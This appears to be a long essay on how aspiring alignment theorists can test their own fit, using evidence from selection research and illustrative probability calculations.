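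An opponent replied that the most famous mathematicians became famous by opening up new areas, which is very different from solving stated problems. The first participant accepted that a talent for inventing new kinds of mathematics might be highly correlated with alignment skill, but doubted that people could easily redirect it after a career in pure mathematics. If inventing is what matters, exercises are a worse guide than a mathematician's reputation, because inventing is the skill they test least.

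They also disagreed about whether anyone could judge a trial. The opponent found it laughable that a young field with no agreed approach might turn Tao down as a poor fit. The first participant thought alignment researchers could recognize promising early ideas, just as English professors could judge Tao's writing. The comparison works only if alignment researchers agree about good work roughly as much as English professors do, and the reviews of Wentworth's post suggest that they don't.

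The opponent also pointed out that Paul Christiano, a researcher known for less formal methods, was a Putnam Fellow, one of the top scorers in a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates. This is weak evidence, because alignment recruits many of its researchers from people who are good at mathematics, so its successful researchers would include contest winners even if their talent made no difference. A better comparison would include contest winners who tried alignment and made no progress, and weaker mathematicians who tried it and did well.

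## What has been measured in mathematics, creativity research and hiring

No published study seems to have followed people from textbook exercises to later success or failure in alignment theory, and the field may be too small for a good one. MATS, the training programme where Wentworth ran workshops, offered places to 126 people for its summer 2026 cohort. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, only 36 had chosen theory as one of their tracks. In a group of 36, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.33, positive or negative, about one time in 20, so a modest but real link between exercises and research success would be hard to distinguish from chance.

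Larger studies have looked at mathematics contests, doctoral admissions and hiring, and a few smaller ones have looked at how people find problems to work on, but none measured whether anyone found a good definition.

### How a good test can seem useless

Predictive validity is how strongly a test result correlates with later performance. Suppose scores on a mathematics test and the quality of later research both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5 across the whole population. If we pick two people at random, the one with the higher score will do better research two times in three.

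If only people in the top 1% take the test, their scores have less than a third of the original spread. Everything else that affects research, such as persistence, taste or a good supervisor, varies as much as before, so it accounts for nearly all the differences in their research. The correlation drops to about 0.18. This is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a study includes only high scorers.

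| Who takes the test | Correlation with research quality | How often the higher scorer of two does better research |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 67% |
| Top half of scorers | 0.33 | 60% |
| Top 10% | 0.23 | 57% |
| Top 1% | 0.18 | 55% |

The test is the same in every row. It ranks people in the general population fairly well, but it is little better than chance at ranking people who are already very good at mathematics.

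The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is a standard test for entry to American graduate programmes. Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, cites a 1993 study of a psychology programme that did not use GRE scores to choose its students. The students' scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with performance in courses on statistics and research methods. The correlations were much lower in a subset of students with a narrower range of scores.

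Selection can even create a negative correlation between unrelated skills. Suppose that skill at proofs and taste in definitions are independent and equally important, and that a field accepts everyone whose total is above average. Among those accepted, a formula in Weissman's paper gives a correlation of −1/(π − 1), or about −0.47, between the two skills. This happens because someone weak at proofs can get in only with good taste, and someone with poor taste only with strong proofs. Researchers in such a field would notice that their best provers tend to have poorer taste, and might conclude that mathematical skill gets in the way, even though the pattern came entirely from the entry rule. This is a reason to be careful with researchers' impressions of who does well in alignment theory, since everyone they know in the field has already got in.

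### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The best evidence that skill at stated problems predicts mathematical research comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the later careers of all 4,710 contestants from 1981 to 2000. About 22% of them earned a doctorate in mathematics.

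After adjusting for country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications in mathematics and 4.3% more citations. The standard deviation of contestants' scores was 11 points. A contestant who scored 27 was therefore about 11 percentage points more likely to earn the doctorate than one who scored 16, and published roughly a third more.

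Some of this reflects career choice. A contestant who became a doctor or a banker counts as having published almost no mathematics, however good they would have been at it. Agarwal and Gaule partly avoid this problem by comparing people who all earned mathematics doctorates. The 145 gold medallists among them were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the top ten departments, but that figure depends on very few people, because only about 0.2% of all the contestants won the medal.

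The Fields Medal also goes only to mathematicians aged 40 or under, which may favour people who develop early. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) therefore used 126 major prizes in science and mathematics. One in 56 gold medallists from the mathematics Olympiad had won at least one of these prizes between 2010 and 2023, compared with one in 862 undergraduate alumni of Caltech, which had the best record of the ten leading universities studied. People who had competed in the mathematics Olympiad won only 12.6% of the mathematics prizes, though some of the other winners were at school when few countries took part. Olympiad success is therefore very informative about who will win a major prize, but it isn't necessary for winning one.

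The contest scores predict later achievement even though each country sends at most six students, so range restriction should be severe. The likely explanation is that the problems are hard enough to spread even these students out. The average score was 16 out of 42, and points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. Agarwal and Gaule would have learned almost nothing from the scores if nearly everyone had scored 40. For the same reason, a mathematics graduate is likely to learn much about their ability only from the hardest exercises in an introductory chapter.

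Opportunity also matters. Contestants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Judging talent by publications alone would underestimate them.

Agarwal and Gaule point out that mathematical research includes forming concepts and hypotheses as well as solving problems. Contestants also have to work quickly, without books or colleagues. Their scores still predict research, which is a good reason not to dismiss exercises as a school skill. But most of that research took place in fields with established definitions, where a mathematician can spend a career on problems that other people stated. The result probably applies well to projects such as extending a published theorem from one time step to several, but it is much weaker evidence about who could formalize the fragility of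 value. The link between scores and major prizes is slightly more encouraging on this point, since prize committees reward new concepts, though they also reward proofs of famous conjectures.

### Entrance tests and physics doctorates

Wentworth wants to recruit people with the skill of a physics postdoc, so evidence on whether tests predict success in physics is relevant. In *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (2019), Miller, Zwickl and colleagues estimated how undergraduate grades and scores on three GRE tests (quantitative, verbal and physics) related to finishing a physics doctorate. They collected records of 3,962 students who started at 24 American programmes between 2000 and 2010.

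The physics test is the closest of these to a problem set. Among American students, those who scored at the 90th percentile were only 7 percentage points more likely to finish the doctorate than those at the 10th, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap on the quantitative test was 12 points for women and 9 for men, and verbal scores made no clear difference. Women with a perfect undergraduate average of 4.0 were 14 points more likely to finish than women with 3.0, and the gap for men was 12 points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the usual admissions criteria fail to predict who completes the doctorate.

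Weissman objected that the model obscured much of the tests' predictive value. Physics and quantitative scores correlated at 0.55, so including them separately divided their shared predictive value between them and made both look unreliable. Weissman compares this to predicting people's height from the sizes of their left and right shoes, where neither size adds much once we know the other, but dropping both would be a mistake. When Weissman combined the two scores, American students at the 90th percentile had roughly twice the odds of finishing as those at the 10th, which is about the difference between a 75% and a 60% chance. The combined score predicted completion slightly better than undergraduate grades did.

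The other main objection is about selection. Miller and colleagues compared students within groups of similarly ranked programmes. A student with low scores at a top programme probably got in because of outstanding research experience or references, which also help people finish. The comparison therefore understates how much low scores reduce the chance of finishing, just as selection made proofs and taste negatively correlated in the earlier example.

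Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020), in *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria”*, answered with a model that left out the ranking groups, and the estimate for the physics test barely changed. But they measured each score relative to the average at the student's own programme, which Weissman considers an even stricter form of the same mistake. They also left out the quantitative test, which was the better predictor.

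Their reply contains some evidence for Weissman's view. It compares several models on an index where a difference of two or less counts as a tie. For all students together, the model with only undergraduate grades did 7.6 points worse than the published model, which also used test scores. But for American women, grades alone did best. Weissman seems right that the tests contain some information, though even the doubled odds leave a lot of uncertainty about any one student.

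The quantitative test is also too easy to separate physicists well. It covers school mathematics, and physicists cluster near the top. The middle half of the students in the study scored between the 81st and 91st percentiles, a range of 10 points, compared with 22 points for all physicists who took the test. That is less than half the wider range, although Miller and colleagues describe it as about two-thirds. The study therefore can't show how students with much lower scores would have done.

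This evidence carries over to alignment theory less well than the Olympiad results. Finishing a doctorate is a crude measure of research ability, and Miller and colleagues note that most people who leave do so for reasons other than ability, such as conflicts with a supervisor. The students also had supervisors, courses and established research topics. An independent theorist often has none of these, so a test that predicts finishing a doctorate may not predict who can choose a good question alone.

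### Tests that employers use

Psychologists who study hiring have far more data. They have compared many kinds of test with later job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. An influential 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the validity of general cognitive tests (their correlation with job performance) at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that earlier reviews had overestimated the validity of many methods, typically by 0.10 to 0.20, because they overcorrected for range restriction.

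For example, suppose a company tests its current staff, and their scores correlate at 0.25 with their performance ratings. If applicants' scores were spread one and a half times as widely as the staff's, the standard correction would raise the estimate to 0.36. That is sensible if the company hired the staff for their high scores on the test. But if it hired them in some other way, their scores may be almost as spread out as the applicants', and the correction would then overstate the test's validity. Sackett and colleagues found that reviewers had often applied correction factors from studies of applicants to studies of existing staff.

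Their revised estimates include the following. The percentages assume bell curves, and the last column gives the nearest equivalent in a test of fit.

| Hiring method | Validity | How often the higher scorer of two does the job better | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% | Explaining a proof to someone who interrupts |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% | A textbook chapter and its exercises |
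| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% | A hundred-hour trial on an open problem |
| General cognitive test | 0.31 | 60% | Unfamiliar puzzles |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers the same way, so an informal chat with a mentor doesn't qualify.

Other psychologists dispute the revisions. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* objects that most of the new figures are in effect uncorrected, and Ones and Viswesvaran defend correcting studies of existing staff in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. Sackett and colleagues reply in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they support corrections when researchers know how the company selected its staff. Published studies often don't report this. Sackett's team also argues that the restriction is usually small in studies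 of existing staff, so omitting the correction lowers the estimate only modestly.

The dispute has limited importance for someone testing their own fit, because even if the old figure of 0.51 is right, cognitive tests would identify the better of two workers only about two times in three. A month of exercises is unlikely to do much better than methods that employers have refined for decades.

The ranking of hiring methods doesn't transfer directly to theoretical research, because it is based on averages over many occupations, and in most of them a supervisor can see fairly soon whether somebody is doing well. A work sample is useful because it contains the important parts of the job. For an electrician, these might include wiring a circuit and finding a fault. A set of proofs samples only part of the work in agent foundations.

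### Evidence from an AI safety fellowship

The closest data from within AI safety come from MATS (2026), which compared its own selection process with mentors' later ratings of its fellows. Applicants in three cohorts took a standard coding test. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher score 70–78% of the time, depending on the cohort.

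Among fellows in the programme, CodeSignal scores did not usefully predict mentors' ratings. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, in groups of 57, 70 and 71 fellows. The pooled correlation is about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so the true correlation among fellows is unlikely to be much above 0.05.

MATS concludes that the coding test doesn't predict performance, and recommends dropping it or giving it less weight. This goes further than the data support. MATS had selected the fellows partly on their coding scores, so few had poor ones, and those who did probably had other strengths. The results are a good reason to ignore small differences between strong coders, but they don't show that the weak coders MATS rejected would have done just as well.

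A five-hour research-engineering test gave a similar result. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares 87 applicants' test results with the overall scores MATS had given their applications. The correlation was 0.05. For the mathematics part of the score, it was −0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to 0.05). All 87 applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, so this is almost no evidence that mathematical skill is harmful or useless.

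A wider sample isn't always better, though. Across all empirical applicants, a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors later ranked had a higher overall score than a randomly chosen unranked applicant 82% of the time. Among applicants who reached the final stage, the figure was only 68%. Range restriction explains part of the drop. But MATS had used the same score to decide who reached that stage, so mentors seldom had the chance to rank low scorers, and the 82% partly reflects MATS's own selection rule.

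All the application information combined explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. These figures are probably too high, because an analysis with that many predictors and fewer than 70 people can explain more than 10% by chance. The ratings are also crude, because although mentors scored four qualities separately, a single general impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation.

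MATS fellows mostly do empirical work, so a coding test is closer to their research than it would be to a theorist's. However, MATS warns applicants to its theory track that "the right formalization is itself part of the work". One mentor there describes fit as roughly proportional to philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. If this were exactly right, and the two skills were independent and varied equally on a logarithmic scale, even a perfect measure of mathematical skill would correlate with fit at only about 0.7 on that scale. A real problem set would correlate less strongly, because it measures mathematical skill imperfectly.

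### Finding the problem

Creativity researchers have studied people before anyone has given them a problem. In the best-known study, which Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described in *The Creative Vision* (1976), 31 students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago each drew a still life, choosing and arranging whichever they liked of 27 objects on a table. The researchers recorded how many objects each student handled, how unusual the chosen ones were, how closely the student examined them, and how late the student settled on the final composition.

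Art experts then rated the drawings without knowing how the students had worked. Students who explored more before and during drawing tended to produce more original work, but exploration was less strongly linked to technical skill. About seven years later, the students who had explored more had been somewhat more successful as artists. A follow-up 18 years after the original study also found a positive link.

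The study had only 31 people, so a correlation has to reach about 0.35 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, and the links with later success were modest. All the students were men at one art school, and success as an artist depends partly on fashion and contacts. Unlike a still life, an original definition of power can also be wrong if it doesn't capture the right concept.

Still, the method could be adapted to the exercises on definitions. A solver could record how many formalizations they considered, how many examples they tried on each, and how late they were still willing to change their minds. Someone who writes down the first formula that comes to mind and spends the rest of the session polishing it is like a student who picks the nearest three objects and starts drawing. Nobody has tested whether these measures predict anything in mathematics, so they are more useful as notes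 than as a score.

Edward Silver and Jinfa Cai (1996) compared how well 509 American middle-school students posed and solved mathematical problems. The students read short descriptions of situations and wrote questions that someone could answer from the information. They also attempted eight fairly difficult problems. Good solvers wrote more mathematical questions than poor solvers, and more complex ones. This fits the view that the two skills are correlated across a wide range of ability.

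Xianwei Van Harpen and Bharath Sriraman (2013) studied high-school students in advanced mathematics courses in China and the United States and found that even these students had trouble posing problems that were both good and new. Skill at solving problems seems to help with posing them, but a strong solver can still be poor at it. The students probably had little experience of posing problems, since schools seldom ask for it, and they might have improved quickly with practice. Writing a new geometry question is also much easier than finding a definition, because the triangles and circles are already defined.

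MATS gave applicants a test that is closer to alignment research, asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction, which mostly requires judgement. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 people took it, and their results had a correlation of only 0.03 with their overall application scores. The test and the application may measure separate skills, but most of these people had already passed a cut-off on the application score, which would weaken any correlation. Mentors later ranked 47% of those with the top test grade and 12% of those with the lowest, although being ranked shows only that a mentor wanted to work with someone. When MATS published the analysis in May 2026, no mentor had yet rated that cohort's research.

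## Turning the results into a decision

A month of exercises and an afternoon on a definition are both weak tests of fit, but together they can change an estimate a good deal. Nobody has measured how often suitable people pass either test, so the percentages in the next few paragraphs are illustrative.

### Combining two trials

Suppose 1,000 people are curious about alignment theory, and 50 of them (5%) would do useful work in it. They all spend a month on exercises. Of those 50, 90% find the exercises comfortable, and so do 40% of the other 950. Someone who finds the exercises comfortable therefore has about an 11% chance (45 out of 425) of being one of the 50. Someone who doesn't has about a 1% chance (5 out of 575).

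Everyone then tries to define an informal concept, and a friend scores the attempt on its cases, counterexamples and consequences. This time 60% of the suitable people succeed, compared with 10% of the others.

| Exercises | Definition | Suitable people | Others | Chance of being suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | Success | 27 | 38 | 42% |
| Comfortable | Failure | 18 | 342 | 5% |
| Uncomfortable | Success | 3 | 57 | 5% |
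| Uncomfortable | Failure | 2 | 513 | 0.4% |

If someone was comfortable with the exercises, producing a good definition raises their chance of being suitable from 11% to about 42%, and failing lowers it to about the starting 5%. Someone who disliked the exercises but produced a good definition is also back at 5%, which they would not have learned if they had given up after the exercises. The two results cancel because, with these numbers, discomfort is six times as common among unsuitable people as among suitable ones, and success is six times as common among suitable people.

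The calculation assumes that the trials are independent within each group, so that among both suitable and unsuitable people, those who were comfortable with the exercises succeed at the definition no more often than those who weren't. This is probably wrong, because a fluent mathematician who would never do useful theory can still write a tidy definition and prove something about it. Suppose that in the unsuitable group, 76 of the 380 people who were comfortable with the exercises succeed at the definition, but only 19 of the 570 who weren't. The group's success rate is still 10%, but the chance that someone who passes both trials is suitable falls from 42% to 26% (27 out of 103).

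Repeating the same trial makes the problem worse. If someone finds four chapters comfortable and counts each as separate evidence, their estimate will rise from 5% to 57%. But anyone who is comfortable with three chapters of probability will probably be comfortable with a fourth, so the four together provide little more evidence than one.

Struggling is strong evidence of poor fit only if suitable people rarely struggle. If 50 of 1,000 people are suitable, missing prerequisites make half of those 50 struggle, and 60% of the other 950 also struggle, then 25 of the 595 people who struggle are suitable. Struggling therefore lowers the chance of being suitable only from 5% to about 4%. If the other 950 lack the prerequisites equally often, more of them struggle, and the chance falls to about 3%. So it is worth using the log to find the cause of a bad month before acting on it.

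The starting figure also matters a lot. Passing both trials raises a starting figure of 1% to only 12%, but raises 20% to 77%. To get a rough starting figure, Rogers-Smith suggests in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* that people ask whether they could have got into a top doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had spent their undergraduate years aiming for one. This is partly to correct for insecurity, since some very capable people misjudge how good they could become. The answer is still a guess, so it helps to try both a low and a high starting figure and see whether the decision changes.

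### Four common patterns

A single probability hides the reasons for a result, and the reasons usually determine what to try next.

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next trial | How to interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys exercises but avoids vague questions | Prefers stated problems, or has never practised stating one | Ten hours extending a known theorem, then ten on a vague question with a partner who keeps asking for examples | If the avoidance fades, it was mostly inexperience. If not, look for work with stated problems, in theory or elsewhere |
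| Enjoys vague questions but avoids exercises | Lacks a prerequisite, finds other people's problems dull, or dislikes having to be precise | Prove or refute one claim about their own definition, learning only the mathematics it needs | If they work willingly, the textbook was the problem. If they avoid this too, theory is probably a poor fit |
| Slow but improving | Thin background, or careful working habits | Four more weeks on a new chapter of similar difficulty, with the same kind of log | If they need fewer hints, continue. If not, the early gains may have come from getting used to the notation |
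| Bored by both | Wrong topic, tiredness, isolation, or dislike of the work itself | Two weeks on another topic with a study partner, and a weekend on a small machine learning experiment | If only the experiment is interesting, try empirical work. If nothing is, rest before repeating the trial |

People should identify their pattern from the log, because they tend to remember their work too favorably. Someone who says they love vague questions may have spent eight hours reading about agency and ten minutes writing a definition. Circumstances can also produce a pattern. Working alone may have done so for the student who earned an A and left theory.

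People who enjoy exercises but avoid vague questions need the next trial at least as much as people who struggled, but they are the most likely to skip it because they have a record of solved problems and feel that things are going well.

### Getting an honest opinion of written work

Solvers judge their own definitions badly because they already know what they meant. An outside reader doesn't have this problem but needs something short to read. Dovetail (2026) reads each applicant's project proposal before deciding, and anyone can write something similar without applying. Two or three pages are enough for the question in plain words, one precise version of it, a case that this version handles well and one that it doesn't, a claim that might be false, and a plan for the next two weeks. The solver should note at the top which parts came from an AI system, because the reader may otherwise judge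 the system's work instead of the solver's.

One way to find a reader is to summarize a researcher's paper and send them the summary with a question about it. Rogers-Smith's guide also mentions a lecture by the researcher Michael Cohen that comes with an assignment, and Cohen was happy to look at the attempts people sent him. That was in 2022, so a solver should check that the offer still stands. Getting no reply is almost no evidence about the quality of the work, since researchers ignore plenty of good email.

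Readers who do reply tend to be polite, which is less of a problem if they are asked to compare several pieces. Several Dovetail fellows have published their work online, so a solver can remove the names from two of those posts and their own piece, send all three to the reader, and ask for a ranking with an explanation. The explanation is more useful than the rank, and coming last is no disgrace, because Dovetail selected its fellows and paid them for months of work.

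Altair found while running research groups that writing skill is largely separate from research skill. The solver should therefore ask the reader about the idea and the explanation separately, or a good definition may score badly because it is poorly explained. If the solver has already scored the same definition, the reader's score should replace the solver's, because counting both would repeat the mistake with the four chapters.

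Outside approval isn't conclusive evidence of fit either. In early 2025, Altair had a grant, a research group and regular invitations to conferences, but had not produced a result in three years of research and was still unsure how skilled they were. Altair had also seen others repeatedly win funding and followers without, in Altair's opinion, making good use of them.

### What happened to Dovetail's applicants and fellows

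A rejection is harder to interpret than a reader's comments. Fourteen people applied for the fellowship that Altair advertised in September 2024. Altair interviewed four and accepted three. Some of the unsuccessful applicants weren't really interested in agent foundations, or had interests too far from Altair's. Others knew too little mathematics, or were so advanced that Altair couldn't have helped them. Of these reasons, a problem set would detect only the lack of mathematics, and the most advanced applicants would have scored very well on it.

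Programmes also have different entry requirements. For a 2026 summer fellowship on the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy required applicants to have already proved original theorems. Dovetail's 2026 call was open to anyone from enthusiastic undergraduates to postdocs. In a 2026 notice, the Oxford Mathematical Institute asked for strong mathematical research ability but not for experience in AI safety. Someone Kosoy turned down for lack of original theorems could still have been a good candidate for Dovetail.

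By mid-February 2025, the four fellows in the earlier round had worked about 1,000 hours in total, or about 250 each, with a mentor and pay of $25 an hour. They had written four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. A beginner who finds nothing new in 50 unpaid hours is doing about as well as one would expect.

The winter 2025–26 fellows had more work to present. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* lists an introduction to computational mechanics, a survey of when rewards can represent preferences, a philosophical argument against the idea that AI systems will converge on one shared model of reality, and several new mathematical results. Two of the mathematical results show how much successful projects can differ.

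*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) starts from an existing theorem that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals almost as well as possible, someone can work out how its environment behaves by watching its choices. For example, suppose a lever works 70% of the time. Before pulling it ten times, the agent bets on whether it will work at most k times or more than k times. A good agent bets on "more" when k is 6 and on "at most" when k is 7, so an observer can infer from the switch that the lever works about 70% of the time.

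The original proof required an agent that never acts at random and a fully observable environment. Cifuentes removed both restrictions and showed that far fewer goals are enough. Cifuentes became a fellow in November 2025 and finished the paper by early February. Dovetail's 2025 advertisement had already suggested looking for a more plausible set of goals, so the problem was largely set in advance. Other people were working on similar problems. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* extends the same theorem to partly observable environments, and Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves related results that also allow random behaviour. Strong solvers can finish a project like this within a fellowship, but others may be working on the same problem. Cifuentes had also hoped to find a more general definition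 of a world model, but the February paper still uses the earlier definitions.

In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Winter Cross chose a vaguer question, whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one. Cross first had to define "very little structure", and chose a lookup table with finitely many entries and one default action for everything else. As the environment grows, more situations are missing from the table, so in the long run its performance grows no faster than that of a system that always takes the default action. A system whose performance grows faster than that of every system that always takes the same action therefore can't be a lookup table of this kind. If it is also a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states), it must contain at least two loops that lead to different actions.

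Cross admits that this is "a long way" from what would make something an agent. It is still a good result by the standards for judging a definition, because something follows from the definition and Cross is clear about what is missing. *Realizability for finite state reactive agents*, by another fellow, also pairs a definition with a theorem. It defines agents with finite memory and proves exactly which behaviours they can produce.

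Cross also worked on the fragility of value. *The Probability of an Event under a Simplicity Prior* describes one difficulty in that work, which was that the probability of a fixed event could be made arbitrarily large or small. Commenting on a related result, Cross pointed out that it does not show how likely a catastrophe is, because that depends on which goals training tends to produce. An outside reader should check whether a beginner has the same habit of saying what a result does not show, which is easy to practise.

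These cases show what selected people can produce with support, but not whether exercises would have predicted it, because Dovetail hasn't published how its applicants did on any exercises or what happened to the people it rejected.

### Costs, stopping and coming back

A month of exercises at six hours a week takes about 24 hours, two attempts at a definition take perhaps five, including scoring, and the trial on an open problem takes 100. That adds up to about five months of evenings and weekends, or a little over three weeks of full-time work. The last trial takes most of that time, so it makes sense to do the shorter ones first.

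But a strict rule about who may continue would be a mistake. In the invented group of 1,000, only 65 people pass both of the short trials, including just 27 of the 50 suitable people. Suppose that everyone who was comfortable with the exercises but failed at the definition gets a second attempt, with a different concept and the same chance of success. About 38 suitable people and 72 others then go on to the open problem. This keeps 11 more suitable people, but 34 more unsuitable people spend 100 hours finding out that they are unsuitable. That seems worthwhile when each of them loses 100 hours, but it would be much less so if each had to leave a job for a year. People should therefore be lenient with themselves early on and stricter as the next step becomes a bigger commitment.

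The decision also depends on pay. Dovetail's 2026 fellowship paid £30 an hour, or about £12,000 for ten weeks full time, but only for UK residents, and its funding required everyone to finish by mid-August. Someone with a 42% chance could reasonably take a fellowship like that between jobs, but would risk far more by resigning to spend three unpaid years on theory.

Rogers-Smith's guide warns that theory is much riskier than work focused on machine learning, because it builds fewer transferable skills and earns less credibility outside the alignment community. A beginner can reduce this risk by favoring linear algebra, probability and learning theory, which are useful in many technical jobs, over topics like Löb's theorem, which few employers ask about. The guide also argues that great work in another area, such as policy or security, is probably better than mediocre technical alignment work,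 since the best contributions matter far more than typical ones. So the right comparison is with a person's best alternative, and a 42% chance may not be enough for someone who is already excellent at something useful.

It is easier to stop at the right time if the conditions are on paper before the trial starts:

- After the month of exercises, stop if most of them are still impossible to begin, the prerequisites are in place, and vaguer hints aren't becoming enough. If the cause is unclear, a month on a different branch of mathematics is reasonable.
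- After two definitions, stop if neither led to a counterexample or a claim, and a third attempt sounds like a chore.
- After the open problem, stop if the outside reader sees little promise and the solver doesn't want to go on. If only one of these is true, find a second reader or try a different problem, but set another end date.

Like 80,000 Hours, Rogers-Smith advises people not to give up as soon as they stop enjoying themselves, but to consider switching if things haven't improved "after a while". Because "a while" is vague, setting an end date helps a person know when to make that decision.

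Stopping needn't be permanent. The solver can write down what would have to change before another trial is worthwhile, such as finishing a course in probability, finding somebody to work with, or having more free time. Without such a change, a second trial will probably go the same way as the first. An exception is a solver who, a year later, is still trying to repair their old definition in idle moments. That is better evidence of interest than anything they felt during the trial, and a good reason to reopen the log.

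Before putting the work away, the solver can turn their notes into an explanation for the next newcomer. Altair thinks most research is badly explained, so a clear account would be useful. It would also give the solver something to show an employer for those five months.
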